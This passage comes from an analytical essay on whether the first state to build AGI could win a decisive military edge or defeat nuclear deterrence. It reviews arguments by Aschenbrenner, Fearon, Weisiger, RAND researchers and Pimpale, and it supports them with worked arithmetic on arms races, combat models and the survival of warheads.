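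But their essay is more cautious than Aschenbrenner's. They doubt that AGI would remove uncertainty from war, and they warn that governments may overestimate an opponent's AGI because nobody has experience with it. The essay is also a newspaper article, not a statement of Chinese policy, which has mostly emphasized spreading existing AI through the economy.

### Three conditions

The argument needs three things to be true:

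- One state gets AGI well before its rivals.
- That state turns AGI into weapons and trained forces before its rivals catch up.
- Its rivals can't copy the AI, or find ways to blunt the weapons.

Simple arithmetic shows how the length of the lead and the speed of conversion work together. Suppose AGI makes a state's military technology advance s times as fast as usual, and a rival gets equally good AI T years later. During those years the leader makes s × T years of ordinary progress and the rival makes T, so the gap between them is

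(s − 1) × T

| Speed-up in military technology | Six-month lead | One-year lead | Three-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 times | 1 year | 2 years | 6 years |
| 10 times | 4.5 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| 21 times | 10 years | 20 years | 60 years |

A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up. At that rate, a three-year lead produces a gap as large as the coalition's over Iraq, but a one-year lead produces less than half of that gap. Military technology would have to advance 21 times as fast as usual for a one-year lead to produce a 20-year gap. The 2.9 row corresponds to the hypothetical missile program in which AI made design instant and halved the time for testing and production. At that speed, even a three-year lead produces a gap of less than six years of ordinary progress.

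Aschenbrenner accepts that "many frictions" could slow things down, but argues that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike technology. He is right, and the Gulf War supports his point. But his estimate of one to three years depends on the size of those frictions, which he doesn't estimate.

His own warnings also weaken the idea that rivals couldn't copy the AI. He argues that security at American AI companies is so poor that China could easily steal the key algorithms or a finished model. If so, the lead would probably last months. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber skills by only a few months, which is also evidence of a short lead, although a government or company that kept its best model secret might hold a longer lead than public comparisons suggest.

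### Five security problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organization, have set out five hard problems that AGI poses for national security. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon uses their list. AGI might:

1. suddenly produce wonder weapons that give a large advantage to whoever has them first
2. shift the global balance of power more broadly
3. help nonexperts build weapons of mass destruction
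4. lead to artificial entities that threaten security by acting on their own
5. make relations between states less stable

The claim that the first state with AGI would gain a decisive military advantage combines the idea of wonder weapons with that of a broad shift in power. Rivals would look for a counter to a single surprising weapon, but they would find it much harder to counter a state whose factories outproduced everyone else's, even if each of its weapons were ordinary.

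Fearon thinks neither danger is likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or preemptive attacks. His judgment relies heavily on nuclear deterrence, so it is less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons.

### Why a perfect planner can still lose

Weisiger distinguishes two advantages an AGI might have over people, making better decisions and making them faster. He is more skeptical about better decisions, because an enemy in war can avoid being predictable. One way to do this is to choose at random among several options, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

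Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender has one reserve force, which can stop an attack in one place. If the reserve is in the wrong place, an attack succeeds 80% of the time in the north, where the ground is good, and 40% of the time in the south. An attacker who always goes north will lose to a defender who anticipates this and waits there. If the attacker instead rolls a die in secret and goes north only on a 1 or 2, the attack succeeds about 27% of the time wherever the defender puts the reserve, so even a smarter defender can't lower that figure.

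Randomness protects a weaker army from being outwitted, but not from being outnumbered or outrun. A defender with two reserves could stop every attack without predicting anything. The choice also stays secret only until the order goes out, as Fearon notes, and then the troops have to move. A defender whose sensors spotted the columns, and whose reserve got there first, wouldn't need to guess.

Weisiger argues that some famous victories were gambles. Germany's plan against France in 1940 depended on the French and British failing to notice the real direction of attack in time. If they had diverted forces to the Ardennes, they could have encircled the German army. An AGI might identify the best available gamble, but the plan could still fail. Weisiger also expects early military AGI to have blind spots that enemies would find and exploit, since today's AI solves hard problems but fails at simple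 ones.

### Speed, counters and supply

Weisiger takes speed more seriously. He accepts that drone swarms acting faster than people could overwhelm local defenses, and that AGI might make almost everything on the battlefield visible. In that case, the conditions that now make it hard to attack a prepared army "might no longer pertain".

He answers that enemies would then concentrate on destroying or defeating whatever gave the AGI side its advantage. Machines wouldn't survive long in heavy fighting, so even a brilliant army could fight only as fast as its factories replaced its losses. A force that lost 10,000 drones a day would lose as many in 200 days as Ukraine produced in all of 2024.

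The evidence that militaries can counter new weapons comes mostly from Ukraine, where the two sides have similar technology and each has had time to respond to the other. If a leader introduced an important new weapon every two months and its rival needed six months to counter each one, the rival would always face several weapons that it couldn't yet stop. The argument from counters therefore depends on how quickly the rival adapts compared with the leader, and a large lead in AI would change their relative speeds.

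It also matters whether AGI would help attackers or defenders more. The two Chinese authors expect it to help attackers. Fearon guesses it would help defenders, because better sensors and firepower make it more dangerous for attackers to cross open ground. Weisiger likewise thinks well-supplied defenses that use advanced AI would become even harder to take. The stalemate in Ukraine fits Fearon and Weisiger's view, at least for land war between well-prepared armies. If they are right, the first state with AGI might be very hard to invade but still unable to invade anyone else. However, if it could destroy a rival's power stations from a distance and stop any reply, it might get what it wanted without invading.

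### After the battle

Weisiger thinks AGI might make it even harder to turn a military victory into political control, as the United States failed to do in Iraq and Afghanistan. AI-written propaganda couldn't reliably persuade people to act against their core interests, and people who suspected that a message came from the enemy's AGI might resist more stubbornly.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects AGI to make occupations easy through persuasion, but a weaker one to anyone who expects it to do so through force. An occupying army has limited soldiers, and its public eventually tires of casualties. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of robotic police under one ruler's control, which would ease both limits. A government that cared little about the welfare of the people it occupied might then hold territory that a democracy with human soldiers would have abandoned. We can't rule this out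 from past failed occupations, since the occupiers were all human, but such a force would need far better robots than anyone has now.

### Fearon's objection to unlimited powers

Some writers argue as if AGI could have any power that the laws of physics allow. Fearon calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. Nobody can describe a defense, because the writer can always add a power that defeats it. Fearon points out that assuming such powers also undermines the case for racing to build AGI. If AGI conferred godlike powers, people couldn't trust even their own government with it, and the sensible policy would be to stop everyone from building it.

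He therefore suggests starting from what a superintelligence couldn't do. Some of these limits come from physics, such as the speed of light, and some from randomness, as in the example of the secret die. Others come from complexity. An AGI couldn't reliably predict a year in advance whether it would rain in Beijing on a given day, and whether two countries will be at war in a few years depends on just as many small events that nobody can observe. Wars are also rare, so nobody could check an AGI's forecasts of them against a long record of similar cases.

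His last limit concerns groups of people with different preferences. Suppose an AGI designs a superb drone swarm, and three military services have to agree on what to cut to pay for it:

| Service | Would cut first | Would cut second | Would cut last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Ships | Jets | Tanks |
| Navy | Jets | Tanks | Ships |
| Air Force | Tanks | Ships | Jets |

Two of the three would rather cut ships than jets, two would rather cut jets than tanks, and two would rather cut tanks than ships. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, and a smarter adviser can't find the majority's true ranking because there isn't one. Fearon cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof of a general version of this result.

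Governments get around such deadlocks by giving someone the authority to decide. Deadlocks therefore slow a democracy with strong military services and an independent legislature more than a state where one leader can impose a choice. They also matter less for a new force that has no existing services to satisfy.

Fearon acknowledges that his limits aren't tight. They show that an AGI couldn't know everything, but the coalition won the 1991 Gulf War without knowing everything. It needed better weapons and information than Iraq had, and an AGI could provide both even though it couldn't predict chaotic systems such as the weather.

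### What superintelligent computers can't do

Edward Geist and Alvin Moon looked for firmer limits in a 2025 RAND working paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*. According to Fearon, they discuss limits set by the laws of physics and by computational complexity, which is how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with its size.

Computational complexity matters in war because armies combine reports from many sensors. Suppose a radar, a camera and a microphone each detect 20 objects, and a computer has to work out which detections belong to the same object. There are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match them, and a machine that checked a billion billion every second would need about 190 billion years to check them all. Clever software avoids checking every one, but this kind of matching is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method that solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case.

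NP-hardness is a weaker barrier than it may sound, because it describes the worst cases. Finding the best route for a delivery van is also NP-hard, but companies still plan good routes because they don't need perfect ones. An army may not need a perfect match either. NP-hardness protects someone who is hiding only if they can create hard cases on purpose and an approximate answer isn't good enough for the attacker.

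Missing information is a stronger barrier. No computer can work out which of two closed sheds contains a launcher if it can't observe any difference between them.

### RAND's four competitions

According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the RAND study by Burdette and colleagues examines what happens when AI removes human brainpower as a bottleneck in war. That assumption favors the optimists. The study covers four contests that occur in most fighting. The last column of the table is an inference about a state that gets AGI first.

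| Contest | RAND's assessment | Likely effect for the first state with AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity against quality | Many cheap robots can beat a smaller and better force | Large, if it can also build more than its rival |
| Hiding against finding | Decoys and false signals keep the battlefield confusing | Mixed, since it would hide and find better but face deception too |
| Central against dispersed command | Leaders set goals and local units decide how to reach them, since each knows things the other doesn't | Small, since better planning doesn't supply missing information |
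| Cyber offense against defense | AI can write software with fewer flaws, which mostly helps defenders | Large at first, while rivals still run old software |

The assessment of hiding contradicts a popular view, expressed by Christian Brose, head of strategy at the weapons company Anduril. He predicted that hiding would become far more difficult, if not impossible, in a world "becoming one giant sensor". Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) counters this view by pointing to the use of generative AI for deception, including faked text and audio messages. The RAND paper describes a hypothetical "fog of war machine", software that would direct swarms of decoys, move troops while no satellite was overhead, generate fake radio traffic and sometimes reveal real forces to add to the confusion.

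Suppose a country hides 10 missile launchers among 90 decoys. A classifier that recognizes 90% of launchers and mistakes 10% of decoys for launchers would flag 18 objects, nine of them real. With 18 accurate missiles, an attacker could destroy nine of the ten launchers. If the country puts out 900 decoys, the classifier flags 99 objects, and the attacker needs 99 missiles. If a better classifier mistakes only 1% of decoys for launchers, 18 missiles are enough again. A tenfold cut in this error rate cancels a tenfold increase in decoys, so the outcome depends on which is cheaper.

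Hendrycks and colleagues list the same fog-of-war machine as a possible superweapon, because it could hide an attacker's intentions. Both descriptions are plausible. Deception would help a weaker state survive, but a leading state with better AI could use it to hide preparations for a surprise attack.

This argument may well be right, but the research behind it is also less independent than it looks, because Geist wrote or co-wrote several of the works. He wrote the RAND study with six others, co-wrote the paper on superintelligent computers, and wrote the book that Fearon cites on sensors and deception. In 2019, he and Marjory Blumenthal had already argued in War on the Rocks that AI might help those who hide at least as much as those who seek.

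### Lanchester's square law

RAND's argument for quantity uses equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Two forces, with A and B units, shoot at each other. Each unit of the first force destroys a enemy units per hour, and each unit of the second destroys b. The numbers a and b measure quality, so

- the first force loses b × B units per hour
- the second force loses a × A units per hour

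During the battle, a × A² and b × B² fall at the same rate, 2 × a × b × A × B, so the difference between them never changes and the side that starts with the larger value wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a force with twice as many units fires twice as many shots, and each of its units receives half as much of the enemy's fire.

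| Cheaper force | Better force | Strength of each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 units of quality 1 | 100 units of quality 4 | 40,000 and 40,000 | Even |
| 300 propeller fighters of quality 1 | 100 jets of quality 9 | 90,000 and 90,000 | Even |
| 950 drones of quality 1 | 300 jets of quality 9 | 902,500 and 810,000 | Drones win, with about 300 left |

ScienceBlog reports that RAND based the figure of nine on the Me 262, Germany's first jet fighter, which was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs would have offset that advantage. In this battle, the 300 jets would kill about two drones for each jet lost. ScienceBlog describes them as killing nine, but that would be true only if the two sides were equal in number.

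Cheap drones can also win because the same money buys more of them. According to an estimate on ScienceBlog, a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie, so equal spending would buy 4.7 drones for each J-20. If a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, the drones would win unless each J-20 was more than about 22 (4.7²) times as effective as a drone.

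However, the square law suits only direct fire between isolated forces without reinforcements, according to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025). With artillery and other indirect fire, strength rises only in proportion to numbers. Under that rule, the 950 drones have a strength of 950 and the 300 jets have 2,700, so the jets win, losing only about 106 aircraft. If the jets could destroy the drones from beyond the drones' range, adding drones would do little except give the jets more targets. An AGI would have good reason to look for weapons that change which rule applies.

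The law also supports the case for a decisive advantage more than RAND's example suggests. If a leader's robot factories built three times as many drones of the same quality, the effect would be the same as making each drone nine times better. A state that led in AI but had few factories might gain much less. China's strength in manufacturing, including its hold on the commercial drone market, could therefore offset much of an American lead in AI.

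### A long lead or a weak opponent

According to ScienceBlog, a RAND paper suggests that a ninefold edge in quality is probably about the most any side can achieve against a sophisticated peer. That seems reasonable for states with similar science and industry, but it doesn't cover Aschenbrenner's case, in which a rival is no longer a peer because it has fallen decades behind.

By his figures, Iraq lost about 97 tanks in the Gulf War for each one the coalition lost, although the two sides had roughly equal numbers. If the square law applied, the coalition's edge in quality was a factor of about 50 to 100, and Iraq would have needed seven to ten times as many tanks as the coalition to match it. The law fits that war badly, because aircraft destroyed many of the tanks and crews abandoned others. Better training and control of the air also helped the coalition, so technology doesn't explain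 the whole margin. Still, the result was far more lopsided than anything in RAND's example.

The replies are therefore strongest when the leader is only slightly ahead of a peer. A rival six months behind already has similar weapons, trained forces and working factories, and the leader has had no time to build a new arsenal. The main exception is software, where the leader could use new abilities at once. The replies all weaken when the lead is several years long, because the rival's counters arrive too late, its old software remains vulnerable, and its advantage in numbers shrinks if the leader has automated its factories. But a long lead doesn't guarantee this, because the leader still has to build the weapons and factories.

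The American nuclear monopoly is a historical test of whether a lead of several years is decisive. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, yet in that period the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Having a revolutionary weapon first didn't by itself let the United States dictate terms to a strong rival. But the United States had few bombs at first and little wish for another war, so the case doesn't show what a ruthless state with a large arsenal could have done.

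The skeptics largely concede that the first state with AGI would have a decisive advantage over a weak state without nuclear weapons. Weisiger expects the gap between armies that use AI well and those that don't to keep growing, and Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Great powers could already defeat such states in open battle, so AGI would mainly let them win faster and with fewer losses. That could still matter a great deal, because fear of casualties is one reason powerful governments now hold back from attacking small neighbors.

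The Aztecs belong with these weaker opponents, and superior technology was only part of why they lost. Tens of thousands of Indigenous allies fought beside the Spanish, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. Their defeat suggests that a leading state could win by exploiting divisions among its opponents as well as by having better weapons.

### What rivals would do in the meantime

Rivals may also act before the leader has finished. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state which tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would provoke sabotage, such as cyberattacks on its training runs or strikes on its data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it could deter such attempts. So although they describe superweapons vividly, they expect rivals to try to stop a leader from acquiring them.

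In the early 1960s, American officials made plans to cripple China's nuclear program. The plans show that governments take such action seriously, but the United States didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A government considering an attack on a data center would similarly fear war, and it would be much less certain about what it was preventing.

Leaders might still act on a mistaken belief about AGI. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. Weisiger thinks military AI will be destabilizing only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. Leaders would have trouble checking those claims because rapid self-improvement could begin unseen inside a company. A rival might therefore have to decide whether to attack without knowing how large the lead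 was.

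## Could superhuman AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A state with AGI might have better drones, larger factories and faster software than any rival, but a rival with nuclear weapons could still destroy its cities. Of all the skeptics' arguments, this one depends least on how good AI is, because a few surviving warheads could do the same damage however capable the attacker's software becomes. To defeat nuclear deterrence, AI would have to help an attacker destroy or stop almost every warhead a rival has.

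### How a weak state deters a strong one

A state has a second-strike capability if it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. States protect this capability by making some of their weapons hard to find or destroy. The United States divides its warheads among submarines, bombers and missiles in hardened silos. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks that can leave their bases in a crisis, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

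In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon explains that nuclear weapons changed international politics by letting a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. The size of each side's army and economy therefore matters much less. His main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and about 2% of China's. Before nuclear weapons, he argues, a determined major power could have overrun such a country unless the smaller country had a strong ally. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but can't safely invade it, and hasn't been able to make it give up its weapons program.

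Fearon infers that even huge economic growth from AGI wouldn't let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment makes the same point in an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He says the United States and South Korea together already have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, but that advantage has given them little power to coerce the North on issues it cares about.

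North Korea is an imperfect example of nuclear deterrence, because nobody invaded it in the more than 50 years between the end of the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. The North already had China as an ally and artillery that could reach Seoul. But its nuclear weapons clearly make an invasion more dangerous than it was, and the example still shows that an enormous economic lead doesn't guarantee control.

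Nuclear weapons don't protect everything a state wants. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. A state will accept a high risk of nuclear war for its own survival but not for a distant island. Goldstein and Salib (2025) note in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They think a state with AGI might win proxy wars far more easily, and that if the United States lost the AGI race, it could still defend its own territory but not police the South China Sea.

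### Fearon's case against a disarming strike

To escape the threat of retaliation, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that disarms its rival or a nearly perfect defense. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. His argument has five steps:

1. The attacker has to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time, because any that survive can retaliate.
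2. This requires thousands of steps by sensors, missiles and people. Automating the human steps would add more hardware and software that could fail.
3. Nobody can rehearse the whole operation, so nobody can reliably estimate its chance of success.
4. The defender can make every step harder, for instance with decoys, random movements and stricter separation of its launch systems from outside networks.
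5. Even a perfect shield against missiles would leave other ways to deliver a bomb.

For the fifth step, Fearon points to Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo that can travel long distances by itself. A state could also hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle small ones into the attacker's country, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. But a hidden bomb deters only an enemy who suspects that it exists, and its discovery could start a war.

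The third step most distinguishes this argument from arguments about weak technology. A disarming strike would happen once, whereas an air traffic system, which also has thousands of parts, runs every day and its operators learn from small failures. An AGI could simulate the strike, but the simulation would depend on guesses about what the enemy had hidden, and no earlier strike would show whether those guesses were right.

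Still, an attacker could test parts of the plan. A navy can follow submarines in peacetime and check, when one returns to port, whether it had been tracking the right vessel. But the attacker can't test all the parts together against an enemy trying to disrupt them. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who was interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, asks whether a president who heard that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would trust the claim enough to attack.

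### The arithmetic of 300 warheads

If a country has 300 warheads and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, 15 survive on average. If the chance of destroying each warhead is p, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is p³⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | About 1 in 5 million |
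| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.965% | 0.1 | 90% |

For a 90% chance of complete success, the attacker can fail only about once in 2,850 attempts. Even against a smaller arsenal of 50 warheads, the attacker would need about a 99.8% chance of destroying each one.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that each warhead survives or is destroyed independently of the others. Warheads on the same submarine survive or are lost together. If the 300 warheads were on ten submarines with 30 each, and each submarine independently had a 95% chance of being sunk, an average of 15 warheads would still survive. But there would be about a 60% chance that none survived and a 40% chance that at least 30 did.

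A single failure that affects every weapon would change the result even more. Suppose the attacker had an 80% chance of cutting all communication between the country's leaders and its forces, and the forces couldn't launch without an order. If the outage lasted long enough for the attacker to find and destroy the surviving weapons, the chance of no retaliation would be at least 80%, even with only a 95% chance against each of the 300 warheads.

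Shared failures can also hurt the attacker. If a new kind of netting fools the software that looks for launchers, it may do so everywhere at once. An attacker who had planned on 99.9% would then leave many more launchers intact than the table suggests.

Strategists disagree about how few weapons would have to survive a first strike for deterrence to fail. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that even 10% of Russia's or China's weapons would do unacceptable damage, so an attacker who destroyed the other 90% would have gained nothing useful. The US government has long favored damage limitation, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On this view, AI that cut the average number of surviving weapons from 15 to three would matter even if it never made a strike safe. Modeling the battlefield can't settle this disagreement, because how much damage is unacceptable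 is a political question.

### Finding submarines and trucks

Winter-Levy thinks submarines are the hardest weapons to find because the ocean is vast and seawater blocks radar. Navies mostly have to listen for submarines instead, and engineers design them to be quieter than the sea around them. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

An AI could search for submarines by combining faint clues from sources like sonar, instruments that sense how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar images of the wake on the surface. Swarms of underwater drones could then follow each submarine. But covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, many of them in waters that the other side patrols. The other side could also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. Since one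 submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, an attacker would have to find every submarine.

History supports both sides. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that in the 1980s many Americans believed their country was close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy says the Navy's advantage was brief and never great enough to make that possible. According to Winter-Levy, Tom Stefanick, whose Brookings work stressed the shortage of labeled data, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

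AI has a better chance against missiles on trucks, because intelligence agencies already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can study. Winter-Levy calls analyzing this kind of data a proven use of AI. Governments also parade the trucks in public, which gives developers pictures to train on. Better analysis would shrink the area where a truck might be, and the attacker could bombard that area with nuclear warheads.

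The size of that area depends on the delay between the last sighting and the arrival of the warhead. A truck that can drive at 40 kilometers per hour in any direction could be anywhere within 10 kilometers after 15 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometers. If AI cut the delay to five minutes, the area would shrink to about 35 square kilometers. If the defender then made the trucks twice as fast, it would grow to about 140. Real trucks mostly follow roads, which helps the attacker, but the defender doesn't need good AI to speed up the trucks, cover the roads with netting, build tunnels or send out decoys.

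### Why a bigger computer may not help

RAND researcher Edward Geist makes a stronger claim, which Fearon partly relies on. Geist argues that no computer can be counted on to combine the reports of many sensors into a complete picture of the enemy's forces. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, explains his two reasons.

One problem is that the reports may be wrong, either because a sensor is faulty or because the enemy planted the information. To decide which reports to trust, an analyst needs a theory about their reliability. More reports can't settle whether that theory is right, because their reliability is also in doubt.

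The other reason is computational complexity, which also makes it hard to match detections from a radar, a camera and a microphone. Each new report helps rule out some possible pictures of the battlefield but adds to the work of reconciling all the reports, and an attacker needs the answer before the submarines move.

Lin admires the book but notes that, as usual with such arguments, the worst cases may never arise and an approximate answer may be good enough. These limits matter less for nuclear deterrence than in most battles, because an attacker whose approximate answer misses one submarine could lose several cities.

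But an attacker with enough weapons could avoid solving the whole problem by striking every object that might be a launcher, including decoys. It would then be limited by its supply of missiles rather than its computing power, and cheaper production could increase that supply. Winter-Levy says he might not go as far as Geist. It is safer to conclude that complexity makes a disarming strike much harder, though perhaps not impossible.

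### Missile defense and the command system

An attacker doesn't need to destroy every warhead before launch if it can shoot down the rest, but current missile defenses are poor at this. Interceptors have less than 30 minutes to find and hit warheads traveling at about 20 times the speed of sound. Decoys that travel alongside a warhead cost much less than another interceptor. AI might learn to tell decoys from warheads, but it would need data on the enemy's decoys, which the enemy has good reason to hide. The enemy could also stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the training data. The skeptics' objection that AI needs too much data therefore applies unusually well to missile defense.

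Missile defense becomes much more useful after a first strike. Pimpale says the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of a hit. If it fired all 44 at the 15 warheads that survived in the example, one or two would still get through on average. With seven interceptors per warhead, or 105 in total, it would have about a 95% chance of stopping all 15. If each warhead traveled with ten convincing decoys, it would need 1,155 interceptors for the same chance. These figures hold only if interceptors miss independently, but a trick that fools one could fool them all.

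An attack on the command system could break the independence assumption more completely than an attack on any other target. The American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some nuclear command bunkers lie about 700 meters underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them, so better targeting might not help an attacker.

Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and the hardest to assess. An attacker would probably need to stay inside the enemy's networks for a long time, and if the enemy noticed, it might think a nuclear attack had begun. The attacker also couldn't test its software on the real system, so it would have to build a copy from incomplete information. Pimpale also doubts that AI could simply hack the systems that warn of an attack, but thinks it could delay or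 confuse the people who use them.

Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed its leadership. These arrangements make it much harder for one cyberattack to prevent every launch.

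### The case for a disarming strike

Pimpale is one of the few writers to describe in detail how AI could make a disarming strike possible, and his scenario doesn't require superintelligence. He imagines that by the mid-2030s AI can do most programming and office work and much engineering, and that either the United States or China has a clear lead.

His plan starts with a surprise attack in peacetime. Russia and China normally keep their missile trucks in garrison, their bombers at known airfields, and most of their missile submarines in port, so the attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea and hit everything else before the defender could launch. Some satellites would use radar to look for submarine wakes, and others would use pulses of light that can detect submarines up to 200 meters down in clear weather. Because satellites would see a submarine only briefly, underwater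 drones would have to follow it.

The attack would come too fast for the defender to fire its silo-based missiles. A submarine-launched missile on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometers in about ten minutes, while Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 to assess a warning and order retaliation. More accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads, which might cut the death toll from millions to tens of thousands. That would make the attack easier for a government to contemplate. Finally, about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, with thousands more on the ground, would stop any missiles the defender had left.

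Pimpale argues that past missile defense plans failed mainly because they cost too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender goes bankrupt first. If the interceptor costs $100,000, a rival must spend ten times as much on each added missile as the defender spends to stop it. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare. It might then never have to attack, since a rival that knew it was helpless might give in.

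Pimpale predicts that AI will cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, but his example needs a hundredfold cut. His predicted cut would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Even a tenfold cut depends on large savings in manufacturing as well as design. Decoys would also tilt the cost ratio back toward the side launching missiles.

Missile defense would also need many interceptors. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, says the United States would need more than 1,600 in orbit to reliably destroy one modern North Korean missile, because a launch could come from anywhere and few interceptors would be close enough to respond. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors would cover about 60 such missiles launched together. That could be enough to stop what was left of an arsenal after a successful first strike, but not if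 the strike had missed most of it.

A defender could also undermine a surprise attack by keeping more submarines at sea and more trucks on the road. This costs money and wears out crews, but it requires no new technology. Pimpale accepts that a higher state of alert would make his plan much harder, but replies that satellites could still find most of the trucks, and that a state with better AI would defeat new countermeasures faster than its rival could invent them.

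### Whose side adapts faster

Pimpale and his critics disagree mostly about that last claim. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than a threatened state adapts. Fearon and Lin assume that the threatened state will respond in time. Lin thinks it also has an advantage, because it knows its own submarines and can test countermeasures on them, while the attacker has to guess.

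Being faster doesn't guarantee that the leader wins, because the two sides are doing different work. Suppose an attacker needs three years to build its satellites and interceptors, and the rival recognizes the threat after one. The rival then has two years to respond. It could build decoys, cover roads or send more of its existing submarines to sea, but it probably couldn't build a new class of submarine. To succeed, the attacker must therefore be able to beat all the cheap and quick responses.

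The answer also depends on whether a rival would notice the advantage AI provides. Launching 100,000 interceptors would be visible for years, although Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise weapons in orbit as something harmless, such as a data center. Better software for analyzing intelligence might leave no trace. If an AI suddenly learned to find submarines in data a navy had already collected, the rival might not know it needed to respond. Winter-Levy regards such hidden breakthroughs, and very fast progress in AI generally, as the most likely ways for a dangerous window to open.

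Even then, a government would have to trust the discovery and plan an attack, and its forces would have to practice in secret. AI can only partly shorten these steps. An AI that could invent entirely new kinds of sensor, or manipulate an enemy's leaders directly, might avoid some of them. Fearon makes an exception for highly effective mind control, which he thinks no nuclear posture could withstand.

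*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time, which helps only if the state can use it to improve its own AI and its deterrent. On this view, the United States probably couldn't disarm China, which has its own AI industry. Russia has a much larger arsenal than China but little AI of its own, so it could decline until its government became vulnerable to collapse. Smaller nuclear states would be at the greatest risk, because a missile shield could intercept the few warheads that survived a first strike.

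That last judgment is a reason to doubt Fearon's North Korea example. North Korea, with a few dozen warheads, is good evidence that deterrence works today, but its arsenal would be among the first that a large lead in AI could threaten. The claim about Russia is more speculative. A state in economic decline can go on for a long time keeping enough nuclear weapons to deter an invasion, as North Korea has, and the collapse of the Soviet Union didn't let anyone seize its territory by force.

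### Fear of losing the deterrent

Deterrence could also fail if leaders wrongly believe that AI is about to defeat it. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that an AI race would cause a war only if it gave leaders a new reason to use force and they decided that attacking was worth the risk. The editors apply his point to nuclear weapons, writing that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack first even if such a strike were a "technical fantasy".

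Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise argue that groundless worries about a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis. To see how, suppose a country's warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of crises without an attack. If its leaders think a rival would attack in only one crisis in 1,000, an alarm means there is about a 9% chance that an attack is under way. If they come to believe that AI has made the rival confident enough to attack in one crisis in ten, the same alarm means a chance of about 92%, and they are far more likely to launch.

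A preventive war, begun earlier to stop a rival from gaining the advantage at all, seems less likely. Rendall and colleagues write that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not destroy the rival's AI program, and that the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal the technology and make better use of it. But Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. A government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively.

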